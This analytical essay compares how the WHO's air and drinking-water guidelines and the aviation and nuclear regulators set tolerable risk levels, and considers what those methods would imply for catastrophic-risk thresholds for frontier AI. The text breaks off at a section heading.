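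Air quality standards vary widely between countries. *Ambient Air Quality Standards and Policies in Eastern Mediterranean Countries* (Faridi, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2023) reports that some standards in the region are up to ten times the current guideline value. *Time to harmonize national ambient air quality standards for global health equity* (Kutlar Joss, Eeftens and colleagues) lists most EU members at 25 micrograms, the second interim target, and Sweden at 20.

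The EU's limit of 25 was lax for a rich region. AirClim's *Air quality standards worldwide* notes that Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and the United States all had lower limits. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that, starting in 2030, lowers the annual limits to 10 for fine particles and from 40 to 20 for nitrogen dioxide. For fine particles, the EU is therefore going straight from the second interim target to the fourth. The directive lets governments postpone the deadline in some areas under set conditions.

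China set its annual limit at 35 micrograms, the first interim target, in 2012. In 2013, 74 major cities began to publish real-time measurements, and Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) puts the annual average at 72, with only three of the cities meeting the standard. The government did not tighten its air quality standards again until February 2026, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Air Quality Standards for First Time in 14 Years* (2026). The annual limit is now 30 until the end of 2030, and will then fall to 25. The limit of 30 is in effect China's own interim target, set between two of the WHO's. A ministry spokesman said that phasing in the change would soften its effect on the economy and society, China Daily reports.

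India's annual standard, set in 2009, is 40 micrograms, which is eight times the WHO's guideline value and looser than even the first interim target. Outlook India's *Congress Demands Urgent Review of Air Quality Standards Amid Rising PM2.5 Pollution* quotes an opposition politician who said 204 of 238 monitored cities were above the standard between October 2025 and February 2026. Those months include the worst of the winter smog, so figures for a full year would be somewhat better. The government has commissioned a revision, and the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur delivered its final technical report in December 2025, about a year late. The website Sea and Job reported afterwards that new standards might follow soon.

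The United States sets its limits through its own scientific reviews rather than the WHO's steps. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual standard from 12 to 9, which is between the fourth interim target and the guideline value. The Trump administration later asked a federal appeals court to strike down the new standard, but the court unanimously upheld it on 26 June 2026 (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). In its opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the court rejected the EPA's new argument that the agency should have considered costs when it chose the number.

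### Whether the targets caused any improvement

An interim target saves lives only if a government puts it into law or policy, the law or policy cuts emissions, and the cleaner air improves health. There is good evidence that governments adopt the targets, weak evidence that the resulting laws and policies cut emissions, and fairly good evidence that the cleaner air improves health.

China very likely took its legal limits for particle pollution from the WHO's interim targets. Its old annual and daily limits were 35 and 75 for fine particles and 70 and 150 for PM10, which all match the WHO's first interim targets. Air Quality News' *China tightens ambient air quality standards* gives the new limits as 25 and 50 for fine particles and 50 and 100 for PM10, which all match the second. A 2012 review of standards for PM10 and sulphur dioxide found that national authorities relied on the WHO's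 guidelines more than on any other resource, and 91% of the countries that answered a survey planned to use the 2005 edition in future revisions.

Average pollution in China then fell to 28 micrograms in 2025, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's air pollution control enters deep water phase*. The 2013 average of 72 covered only 74 cities, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the fall is too large for that to explain most of it. The fall came during a decade-long government campaign against smog. The limit of 35 gave the campaign a goal, and officials might have done less without one, but nobody can observe what China would have done with a different limit or none.

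India's experience shows that a target achieves little by itself. Its National Clean Air Programme, which began in 2019, set targets as percentage reductions instead of concentrations. It first aimed to cut both PM10 and fine particles by 20% to 30% from 2017 levels by 2024. In 2022 the government changed this to a cut in PM10 of up to 40%, or compliance with the national standard, by 2025–26. *Tracing the Hazy Air 2026*, a report by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), examined 100 cities in the programme that had enough data. It found that 51 had achieved the original target for PM10 and 23 the revised one, while PM10 had risen in another 23. Of the 77 cities that improved, 68 were still above the national standard.

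Even the improvements are hard to attribute to the programme. The Health Effects Institute's *Assessment of Changes in Air Quality in Indian Cities* notes that the programme overlapped with stricter vehicle emission rules, wider access to cooking gas, state and local measures, and changes in the economy and the weather. The same problem arises almost everywhere, because governments that adopt air quality targets tend to do several other things at the same time.

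Global trends also count against interim targets having a strong effect. Every country has been able to use the same targets since 2005. Average exposure to fine particles has fallen in Europe, the Americas and the western Pacific but risen elsewhere, and the world average has stayed about level. In 2019 more than 90% of people still lived in places where fine particles exceeded 10 micrograms per cubic metre. WHO states that interim targets have helped places reach the guideline values, but it cites no study comparing countries that adopted a target with similar countries that did not.

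The evidence that cleaner air saves lives is stronger. Besides the cohort studies, a study in Dublin suggested that a ban on burning coal reduced deaths, and a study across the United States found that life expectancy rose most where fine particles fell most. The effects of particular policies are less certain, and a systematic review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, concluded that more research was needed.

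The interim targets have clearly shaped some national laws. They have also accompanied large improvements in at least one very polluted country, though it is unknown whether they caused those improvements. I would guess that they help governments that already intend to act, by giving them a goal they can defend at home, and make little difference to the others.

### Whether an interim target becomes a resting place

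Critics of interim targets can argue that a government will reach the easy step, declare success and stop. Legal limits do tend to stay where they are for a long time. China and the EU have each kept their limit at one interim target for longer than most governments last. China's limit stayed at 35 for 14 years, and the EU's limit of 25, set in a 2008 directive, will stay in force until 2030.

But a limit can stay the same while the air gets cleaner. Beijing met the Chinese standard of 35 micrograms in 2021, and its average still fell to 27 in 2025, according to Caixin's *China moves to tighten air quality standards as Beijing reports best-ever skies* (2026). By then the national average was also well below the limit, at 28. If officials had treated 35 as good enough, concentrations should have levelled off near it.

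China's case also suggests that governments sometimes tighten legal limits after the air has already improved. By 2024, 74% of Chinese cities met the old standard, and the national average was already below 30 before the new limit of 30 took effect. For a typical city, this transitional limit mostly protects gains it has already made. The limit of 25 is more demanding, and about 60% of cities still exceed it (Bloomberg, 2026).

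India is a poor example of a country stopping at an interim target, because its standard has never been as strict as the first one. Its 2009 limit has lasted even though most cities fail to meet it, so the obstacle is evidently not complacency after an early success. A looser target would not have helped much, because the first interim target, 35, is only slightly stricter than India's current standard.

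The United States has a legal mechanism to keep limits from becoming outdated. The EPA is supposed to review its standards thoroughly every five years (Legal Planet, *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock*, 2026). A review doesn't guarantee a stricter limit. The EPA kept the fine-particle standard unchanged during the first Trump administration, and the next administration tightened it.

These cases partly support the objection, but the problem seems to be the lack of a deadline more than the use of interim targets. The WHO sets no timetable for moving from one target to the next, and countries that used the targets without one stayed at the same target for well over a decade. The new Chinese and European rules both specify the year in which the stricter limit takes effect. It is too early to know whether either limit will take effect on schedule.

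### Four editions in 34 years

The WHO has published four editions of its outdoor air guidelines, in 1987, 2000, 2005 and 2021. Between editions, it has changed both the values and what a guideline value means.

The 1987 edition covered 28 pollutants and was meant for Europe. For 19 of them, the experts used a method from toxicology in which they looked for the highest exposure with no observed harm, or the lowest with some, and allowed a margin for protection. Particles did not fit this method well. WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Particulate matter* (2000) reports that the first edition treated particles and sulphur dioxide together and measured particles partly as "black smoke", which is based on how dark they are. Too few studies covered the particles that reach deep into the airways, so the experts estimated a value for these from their ratio to total dust.

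Evidence accumulated during the 1990s, and the second edition covered 35 pollutants. It gave no guideline value for particles, only a curve relating concentration to harm, and left each government to choose a point on the curve. The same edition said that where a pollutant has no clear threshold, regulators must use informed judgement to decide which risks are acceptable. This approach was consistent with the science but demanding for countries with few air pollution experts of their own.

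The 2005 edition returned to a numerical guideline value. The evidence still showed no threshold, but the working group decided a curve alone was of little use to policymakers, especially in countries with limited scientific resources. It set the annual value for fine particles at 10 micrograms, near the bottom of the range in which studies had found effects. That figure depended largely on two American cohort studies, which estimated exposure from one or a few monitors in each city. The 2005 edition was also the first the WHO intended for the whole world, so it needed interim targets.

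In 2000, the WHO tried to avoid the question of acceptable risk from particle pollution by publishing only the evidence, but it gave up that approach within about five years. Its experience matters for anyone who hopes to do the same.

The 2000 edition defined a guideline value as a concentration below which experts expect no adverse effects, though it did not guarantee their absence. The 2021 definition instead concerns only exposures above the guideline value. The 2021 glossary still contains a version of the older wording, which is probably why it conflicts with the methods chapter.

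### Why the values moved in 2021

New evidence accounts for only some of the changes between 2005 and 2021. Others came from a new method or a different choice of health outcome.

| Pollutant and averaging time | 2005 (µg/m³) | 2021 (µg/m³) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, annual | 10 | 5 | Studies found more deaths at exposures below 10 |
| Fine particles, 24-hour | 25 | 15 | The annual value fell |
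| Nitrogen dioxide, annual | 40 | 10 | The experts considered deaths instead of illness in children |
| Sulphur dioxide, 24-hour | 20 | 40 | A calculation replaced a precautionary judgement |
| Ozone, 8-hour | 100 | 100 | A new calculation gave the same result |

WHO says it cut the guideline value for fine particles from 10 micrograms to 5 in 2021 mainly because of new evidence of harm below 10, not because its procedure had become more formal. Researchers could by then estimate exposure with satellites and computer models, so they could study whole nations, including rural areas with no monitors.

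The nitrogen dioxide value of 40 micrograms had a much weaker basis. It came from a 1997 document that considered illness in children whose homes had gas cookers. The document used a background level of 15 and reported significant harm when indoor sources added 28 or more, for a total of about 43. It proposed 40 because that would "avoid the most severe exposures". This left almost no margin, and the 2021 group reads the passage as an admission that significant harm would occur at 40 itself.

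In 2021 the group looked instead at deaths among people with long-term exposure. It found a relative risk of 1.02 for each additional 10 micrograms per cubic metre. It averaged the low exposures in five studies, which gave 8.8, and then settled on 10. The guideline value for nitrogen dioxide fell from 40 to 10 mainly because the experts asked a different question, and 40 had never been a good estimate of where harm begins.

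The daily guideline for sulphur dioxide instead rose, from 20 micrograms to 40. The 2005 experts doubted that sulphur dioxide caused the harm associated with it, and they could not identify a level without effects. They chose 20 as a precaution, without a formal method. The 2021 group had no annual value from which to calculate a daily one, so it aimed for a risk similar to that of the other pollutants on their worst permitted days. For ozone, that risk was up to 1.72% more deaths. An extra 30 micrograms of sulphur dioxide would produce about 1.8% more deaths, so the group added 30 to a typical background of 10 to get 40.

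The evidence of harm had not weakened. The group rated the link between daily sulphur dioxide and deaths as high certainty, and by its figures about 1.2% more people die on a day at 40 than on a day at 20. It acknowledged that its choice of background level was somewhat arbitrary, but considered 40 better justified than 20 because the new figure came from a stated calculation consistent with the other daily values.

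The group made the limit less protective for the sake of consistency. Allowing this is reasonable, because a revision procedure that could only tighten limits would preserve every excess of caution in earlier editions, even if no one could still defend it. The choice of benchmark is harder to justify, because matching the risk from ozone only makes sense if that risk is acceptable, and the group never argued that it was.

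When the WHO lowered its guideline value for fine particles from 10 to 5, it kept the existing interim targets of 35, 25 and 15 and made 10 the fourth, rather than respacing all the targets between 35 and 5. A country with a legal limit of 10 therefore went from matching the guideline to being one step short of it, without changing its law. Keeping the existing targets made the revision less disruptive for countries with higher limits, which could continue towards 25 or 15 as planned. The WHO treated nitrogen dioxide in the same way, and the old guideline value of 40 is now the first of three interim targets.

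### The long gap between editions

The WHO's experts agreed on the earlier values in October 2005, and the new edition appeared in September 2021, almost 16 years later. The revision itself took about five years. The group first met in 2016, spent several years on methods and systematic reviews, and finished the values in 2020 before an outside consultation.

Stable values have some merit because cleaning up a city's air takes years, and officials can hardly plan for a target that keeps changing. The estimate for fine particles also stayed the same after two more years of studies, which suggests that frequent revision would not always have changed much.

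But the long gap also kept poor values in use. The 2005 edition carried over the nitrogen dioxide value from earlier editions, so a figure with almost no safety margin remained the world's reference point until 2021. The EU used that value, 40, as its legal limit and will keep it until 2030, so a weak guideline value can remain in law for years after the guideline has changed.

The American system reviews standards more often but is more exposed to politics. The law firm Bracewell (2026) thinks that the June 2026 ruling may make it easier for the EPA to reopen a standard between regular reviews, without the extensive analysis those reviews usually involve. An agency could use that freedom to respond quickly to new evidence, or to loosen a limit that a new government dislikes. The WHO's procedure is slower, but it required its experts to publish the reviews and calculations behind each change,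 including the one that doubled the sulphur dioxide value.

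## How an acceptable level of risk is chosen

The WHO's air guidelines leave governments to decide how much harm from pollution to accept. But the WHO sets a figure for acceptable harm from drinking water, and aviation and nuclear regulators set figures for accidents. Each chose its figure by a different method, and most of these methods have problems when the harm is as large as AI might cause.

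### The tolerable risk in drinking water

Some chemicals cause cancer by damaging DNA, and toxicologists assume that any dose of such a chemical carries some risk. Any limit above zero therefore has to allow for some cancers. WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022) set the limit at the concentration that would cause at most one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people who drink the water every day for 70 years.

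To find that concentration, toxicologists usually start with data from animals given high doses and use a mathematical model to extend the curve down to the low doses found in tap water. For acrylamide, a residue of a product used in water treatment, the WHO based its limit of 0.5 micrograms per litre on tumours in female rats. No experiment can check the curve at such low doses, so the WHO uses the upper end of the estimated range of risk and says that the true risk is probably lower and may be close to zero.

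A country that prefers a different level of risk can rescale the limit. For acrylamide, a risk of one in 10,000 would allow 5 micrograms, and one in a million would allow 0.05. For carcinogens in air, WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Criteria used in establishing guideline values* (2000) promised the concentrations for risks of one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million, and left national authorities to choose among them. The drinking-water guidelines use the same kind of calculation but make one in 100,000 the default.

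Most waterborne illness comes from germs, not chemicals. To compare a bout of diarrhoea with a fatal cancer, the WHO uses the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Each illness has a severity between 0, for good health, and 1, for death. Analysts multiply the severity by the length of the illness, and count each death as the years of life it cost. For rotavirus, which causes diarrhoea in young children, an average case in a developed country works out as follows:

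| Outcome | Share of cases | Severity | Time lost or spent ill | DALYs added to the average case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild diarrhoea | 97.5% | 0.1 | 7 days | 0.0019 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 2.5% | 0.23 | 7 days | 0.0001 |
| Death | 0.015% | 1 | 70 years | 0.0105 |

The total is 0.0125 DALYs, and the rare deaths make up 84% of it.

WHO defines the tolerable burden as one millionth of a DALY per person per year. In a city of one million people, the limit for each hazard in the water is therefore one year of healthy life lost annually across the whole population. That would allow about 80 cases of rotavirus a year, or about 670 cases of Cryptosporidium, a parasite that seldom kills. This limit is roughly equivalent to the cancer limit of one extra case per 100,000 people over 70 years. In the same city, the cancer limit allows one case every seven years, so the two limits match if each person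 with cancer loses about seven years of healthy life.

Where the WHO sets the tolerable burden, it gives no reason for choosing one millionth over, say, three millionths. It calls the figure a baseline from which countries can negotiate their own. If people already catch a lot of disease from food and poor sanitation, cleaner water alone will do little for them, so the WHO suggests that a limit 10 or 100 times looser may be more realistic. These looser limits resemble the interim targets for air, but they are explicitly levels of tolerated risk. Each country makes the final judgement, and the WHO wants society as a whole to have a role in it.

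The WHO's choice of words also reflects a judgement about benefits. Toxicologists set an "acceptable" daily intake for food additives and pesticide residues because people use additives and pesticides for a purpose. The WHO prefers "tolerable" for contaminants, which usually have no purpose, meaning that it permits the exposure without approving of it.

According to Water Online (2026), a new edition supersedes the 2022 text. The new edition keeps the tolerable burden of one millionth of a DALY. WHO does not mention the cancer risk in its list of the main changes.

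### From a tolerable burden to a treatment plant

Officials work backwards from the tolerable burden of disease to the water treatment that would achieve it. They do this because the tolerable concentration of germs, typically less than one organism in 10,000 litres, is too low for a water company to check by testing tap water. In WHO's example, river water contains ten Cryptosporidium organisms per litre, and a plant must remove 99.99987% of them. The operator has to show only that the filters and disinfection perform that well.

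The same limit on harm can require different safeguards in different places. In low-income regions, 1,000 cases of rotavirus cause a loss of 480 DALYs, compared with 14 in high-income regions, because many more children die. More of the population is also under five and therefore at risk. To meet the same limit with equally dirty river water, a treatment plant in a low-income region can let through only a hundredth as much of the virus as one in a high-income region, a difference that a limit on the virus itself would not reflect.

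Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to derive their capability thresholds by working backwards from a tolerable level of harm. They point out that American nuclear regulators also use risk limits in this indirect way. For AI, the hardest step to support with evidence is estimating how much harm a capability causes. Water engineers know roughly how likely one swallowed organism is to cause an infection, because researchers have deliberately infected healthy volunteers. No comparable figure exists for the chance that advice from an AI model leads to an attack.

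The water limits also apply to each hazard separately, which the WHO justifies by saying that in practice the danger often comes from a single hazard. But a city whose water contained ten hazards, each exactly at its limit, would bear ten times the tolerable burden without exceeding any limit. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it set separate limits for cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, or for each developer.

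### Arsenic, where the limit follows what is practical

Arsenic occurs naturally in groundwater and causes cancers of the skin, lungs, bladder and kidneys. WHO's guideline value is 10 micrograms per litre. At that concentration, WHO cites estimates of 30 extra bladder and lung cancers per 10,000 women and 37 per 10,000 men in the United States. These risks are 300 to 370 times the usual tolerable risk of one in 100,000. A like-for-like comparison would show a wider gap, because the usual limit relies on cautious upper estimates and the arsenic figures are best estimates.

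If the risk from arsenic falls in a straight line with its concentration, a limit that met the usual standard would be about 0.03 micrograms per litre. Natural waters usually contain up to 1 or 2 micrograms per litre. Laboratories can reliably measure arsenic only down to between 1 and 10. Conventional treatment should reach 10, although a carefully run plant can get to 5 or lower. The WHO chose 10 for these practical reasons. It labels the value provisional and asks suppliers to keep arsenic as low as they reasonably can.

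The value once had some support from toxicology as well. An expert committee had set a tolerable weekly intake consistent with 10 micrograms, but withdrew it after finding that it was very close to an intake that might cause measurable harm. The WHO kept the 10-microgram limit anyway because many countries cannot meet even that.

The risk estimates are doubtful because nobody knows whether the straight-line relationship between dose and risk holds at low doses, and some studies of places with slightly more than 50 micrograms per litre found no harm. The WHO accepts that its estimates may be too high, but they would have to be several hundred times too high for 10 micrograms per litre to meet the usual standard.

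Health Canada's *Draft Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality, Arsenic* (2025) proposes lowering the Canadian limit from 10 to 5 micrograms per litre, which it estimates would reduce the extra lifetime risk of lung cancer from 7 to 3.5 in 1,000. Its figure for the current limit is about four or five times the WHO's estimate for lung cancer. The risk at the proposed limit would still be above what Health Canada considers essentially negligible, because that limit too depends on what treatment can achieve. Health Canada also expects the proposed limit to be costly for small communities. In June 2026, Canadian Water Network's *What's new in Canada's drinking water quality guidelines?* (2026) still listed the final arsenic guideline among the work planned for 2026–2027.

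Practical considerations can also make a limit stricter. A limit based on health alone would be 0.9 milligrams per litre for aluminium, which water treatment plants add to remove dirt and germs. Well-run large plants can keep the level to 0.1, so the WHO recommends that limit for them. Meeting it costs them little, and the same careful operation helps remove germs.

The provisional value for arsenic, 10 micrograms, has not changed since 1993, and most high-income countries have adopted it as their legal standard. A limit of this kind should be updated when the technology improves, and methods of measuring and removing arsenic have improved since the value was set.

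An AI limit could easily have the same limitation. If a regulator set it at the smallest increase in danger that current tests can detect, or at the level that current safeguards can achieve, the limit would reflect only what those tests or safeguards can do. It might still be the best available limit, as 10 micrograms was for arsenic. But the regulator would need to disclose how it set the limit, estimate the remaining risk, and name the technical advance that would trigger a revision.

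### How ignorance tightens a limit

Toxicologists believe that most poisons that do not damage DNA are harmless at a small enough dose. They find the highest dose that did not harm animals and divide it by an uncertainty factor. This factor is usually 100, which is 10 for differences between species multiplied by 10 for differences between people.

Anatoxin-a, a nerve poison made by bacteria in lakes, is a simple example. In a 28-day study of mice, the WHO selected 98 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day as the dose without effect. An adult of 60 kilograms is assumed to drink two litres a day and to get all of the poison from water:

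98 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.98 micrograms per kilogram per day

0.98 × 60 ÷ 2 = about 30 micrograms per litre

The first factor of 10 protects people in case they are more sensitive than mice. The WHO's European office explains that scientists usually do not know which species is more sensitive, and that people may be less so.

Toxicologists make a limit stricter by adding further factors when the evidence has gaps. For antimony, a metal that can leach from pipes and fittings, rats showed no harm at 6 milligrams per kilogram per day, but the study lasted only 90 days, so the WHO divided that dose by the usual 100 and then by another 10. After allowing for antimony in food, this gave a limit of 20 micrograms per litre. If a lifetime study had found the same harmless dose, the limit would have been about 200 micrograms per litre.

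Unlike uncertainty factors, the method behind the air guidelines can loosen a limit when research is missing. Fewer studies of clean air would probably have produced a looser limit for fine particles, so the burden of missing research falls on the public. Uncertainty factors shift much of that burden to whoever wants to use or discharge the substance, which gives them a reason to pay for better studies.

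A newer technique strengthens this incentive. Toxicologists fit a curve to all the data, rather than relying on a single harmless dose, and find the dose that causes a small increase in harm, such as 5%. They use the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose as the starting dose for setting the limit. A better study narrows the interval, which raises the starting dose and usually allows a looser limit.

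For AI, the method's most attractive feature is that gaps in the evidence make the limit stricter. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else and can best afford to study it. Under this method, it would have to fill the gaps or accept tighter restrictions. If regulators instead needed proof of danger before imposing a limit, the developer would benefit from not looking for evidence of danger.

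The factors are still conventions. The WHO's European office says that no simple formula can produce them and that choosing one "requires experience, wisdom and judgement". The main justification for setting the species factor at 10 rather than 5 is long practice. The WHO's rule is to call a value provisional when the total factor reaches 1,000, although its entry for antimony lacks that label.

A limit can be tightened to allow for uncertainty only up to a point. The WHO considers the data on anatoxin-a too poor for a formal guideline value, so it offers its figure of 30 micrograms only as a reference for emergencies and considers it too uncertain for use in regulations. The method also needs a harmless dose to start from and a scale on which to divide it. Toxicologists can divide a dose in milligrams by 100, but AI capability has no accepted unit that can be divided in this way.

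### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Engineers set limits on the chance of an accident, usually without looking for a harmless dose. The American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure has a more modest origin than its precision suggests. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this severity and divided the allowance equally among them:

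1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000 × 1/10 = one in a billion

The assumption of 100 failures was admittedly arbitrary, but the rest of the calculation relies on a safety record that passengers had in effect accepted by continuing to fly. AI has no equivalent record for catastrophic harm, so a regulator has no figure for the first term of the calculation.

Engineers estimate how often a new aircraft will fail by combining the failure rates of its parts, because testing it for a billion flight hours would be impractical. If two independent systems each have a one in 32,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. This calculation works only if the failures are independent. Two safeguards on an AI model may share a weakness, for instance because the same trick gets past both, and multiplying their failure rates would then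 make the model look far safer than it is.

The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the number, because a limit set per hour of use allows more accidents as use grows. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year and just meets the overall allowance of one accident per ten million hours would have five accidents a year. If a billion people each used an AI system for an hour a day, a catastrophe rate of one in a billion per hour of use would mean one catastrophe a day.

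British nuclear regulation uses two limits for each risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

In a 1949 coal-mining case, a British court explained that this duty lets an employer refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a filter would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over the life of a plant, and officials value each prevented death at £2 million, so the filter is worth £200,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it at £300,000, but British law would probably require the operator to install it, because £300,000 is not grossly more than £200,000.

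This arrangement relies less on any single number. If the upper limit is somewhat too lax, the duty still requires the operator to reduce risk further. If a risk estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the operator's obligations will often be the same.

Regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. For a nuclear accident that causes 100 or more deaths, Britain's upper limit is a chance of one in 100,000 a year, and its lower limit is one in ten million. The Netherlands has used a steeper scale for chemical plants, where an accident that kills ten people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 no more than once in ten million years. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times rarer. One argument for such a scale is that a disaster also destroys families, local services and trust, so 100 deaths in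 one accident do more damage than 100 separate deaths.

Some limits also depend on who is exposed. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons because the people there are especially vulnerable.

### What these methods would give for AI

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capability, and most have. Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to define the risk itself, but their template leaves the amount of damage and the probability blank. Whoever fills these in has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty in all of these.

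*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes recommendations for eight categories of risk, from weapons and cyber attacks to discrimination and economic disruption. It advises policymakers to act before harm occurs and to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, since data are scarce and capabilities change quickly. The WHO sets provisional values for similar reasons, and both approaches run the risk that a rough first figure will stay in force for decades.

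The acceptable level of risk for human extinction, the most extreme harm, varies enormously with the method used to choose it. The figures below come from simple calculations for a world of 8 billion people, and no regulator has proposed them.

| Method | Highest tolerable chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| British nuclear upper limit for one person's death | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost-benefit analysis, if AI brings $1 trillion a year | 1 in 100,000 |
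| British "broadly acceptable" level for one person's death | 1 in 1 million |
| A thousandth of the natural risk of extinction | 1 in 100 million or less |
| British nuclear upper limit for 100 deaths, scaled up | 1 in 8 trillion |

The highest figure is 800 million times the lowest.

### Borrowing limits from other industries

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens that year. A limit of one in 10,000 per person would therefore permit a one in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, or about 1% over a century. The British regulators did not mean the figure to be used this way. A nuclear plant endangers relatively few people, and the individual limit makes sense there because a separate limit covers large accidents.

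Scaling up the limit for large accidents leads to the opposite problem. Extinction would kill 80 million times as many people as an accident with 100 deaths. If the permitted probability falls in proportion, it is about one in 8 trillion a year, and on the Dutch scale it would be several billion times smaller still. Even with proportional scaling, a pandemic that killed ten million people would have to be rarer than once in ten billion years. No analyst could show whether an AI system meets such a limit.

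People at risk from frontier AI may also benefit less from it, and have less say in it, than people exposed to the risks of aviation or nuclear power. Airline passengers choose to fly and get to their destination. People who live near a nuclear plant may not have chosen it, but they use electricity and can usually vote for the government that licensed it. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could kill people who have never used one and who live in a country with no say over its developer. Koessler and colleagues list consent among the possible conditions for accepting a risk, and most of the people exposed to this one have not consented, even indirectly.

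These differences are reasons to set a stricter limit than other industries have, but larger benefits would be a reason to set a looser one. If AI prevented a million deaths a year through better medicine, an extinction risk of one in 8,000 a year would cause as many deaths, on average, as AI prevented. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths among people alive now would accept that trade, but someone who thinks it wrong to impose a risk of death on people without their agreement would reject it, however many others it saved.

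### Cost-benefit analysis

American regulators value a prevented death at roughly $12.5 million. They derive such figures from how much people want in return for taking small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra one in 10,000 chance of death for $1,250 more in pay, they receive $12.5 million in total and one of them is expected to die as a result.

At this value per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $100 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. An AI system that brought benefits of $1 trillion a year would break even at an extinction risk of one in 100,000 a year. With benefits of $10 trillion, it would break even at one in 10,000. The tolerable risk thus depends on a forecast of AI's economic benefits, and the companies that sell AI have an interest in making that forecast high.

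The price stops making sense when the risk is extinction. Someone who takes $1,250 for a small risk of death would not accept $12.5 million for certain death. The calculation also assumes that most people survive to enjoy the benefits, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. It counts only people alive today, and including the generations that would never be born makes the loss many times larger, perhaps so large that no economic benefit could justify a measurable risk.

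Cost-benefit analysis is much better suited to smaller and more frequent harms. Cyber attacks mostly cause financial losses, they happen often enough for insurers to collect data, and most victims can recover. A regulator could set a limit by comparing the extra damage a model is likely to cause with its value to the people who defend computer systems. The estimate would be rough, but the regulator could check it against later losses.

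### Public preferences

Since the public would bear the risk, one could ask people how much they would accept. Researchers can also infer this from people's behavior. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of various activities and estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with a similar benefit. By that measure, most people would want a very strict limit on AI risk, because they cannot opt out of a catastrophe.

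Behaviour is an unreliable guide to how much risk people find acceptable. People take dangerous jobs because they need the money, and they often do not know the risk. Their current use of AI is weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk they would accept, because refusing to use a chatbot would not protect them from someone else's misuse of it.

Direct questions avoid that problem, but the answers depend heavily on wording. A risk of one in a million a year and a risk of one in 10,000 a century are practically the same, yet the second sounds 100 times larger. A question that mentions cures for cancer will probably get a different answer from one that mentions only the danger. Few people have any experience with probabilities this small, so a precise answer may reflect the options on the questionnaire more than a settled opinion.

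Surveys also cannot settle the moral question of imposing a risk on people who have not consented to it. If 60% of respondents accept a certain risk of catastrophe, the other 40% still face it, as do people in countries where no survey was held. Surveys can, however, show that a proposed limit is far from what the public wants, and which harms people most want to prevent.

### Natural background risk

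A regulator can also compare a new risk with those that people already face. In the 1980s, American nuclear regulators adopted the goal that, for someone living near a reactor, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. This approach is appealing because such a small added risk would hardly change anybody's life.

For extinction, the obvious comparison is with the risk from natural events such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years. If the natural risk had been one in 100,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been only about 5%, so the true risk is probably lower. A limit set at a thousandth of the natural risk would be one in 100 million a year or less. This estimate starts from a fact, but it is not conclusive, because nobody would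 be around to make it if the species had died out.

Both the 0.1% figure and the use of natural risks as the baseline are still choices. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are probably much more dangerous than asteroids. If a regulator counted these human-made risks as background, the allowance for AI would grow as the world became more dangerous, which seems backwards. A natural risk also doesn't give anyone the right to add to it, just as arsenic in natural waters would not excuse a factory for discharging a little more.

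Background risk is more useful as a check on other methods. If a cost-benefit calculation permits a chance of extinction ten times the natural chance, its supporters should have to defend that result openly. The comparison is also easier to explain to the public than a figure derived from the pay of people in dangerous jobs.

All of these methods produce limits on the probability of catastrophe that are far below what anyone can currently measure. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and companies will be more tempted to do so when no evidence could prove an estimate wrong. They therefore want risk limits to inform decisions about AI without determining them. The British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable could help when risk can't be measured, because a regulator can ask what a safeguard costs and whether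 competitors already use it without knowing whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion. But somebody still has to set and justify an upper limit on risk, so that a regulator can decide when a model is too dangerous to release even with every reasonably practicable safeguard in place.

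## What the evidence says about AI capability and harm

To set an upper limit on AI risk, a regulator needs some idea of how harm changes as AI systems become more capable. For fine particles, the WHO could draw on studies of millions of people that measured exposure in micrograms per cubic metre and harm mainly in deaths. For AI, researchers have no agreed measure of exposure, and the worst feared harms have never happened. The evidence is mostly trials on stand-in tasks, reports of cyber attacks and expert opinion.

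### What could stand in for exposure

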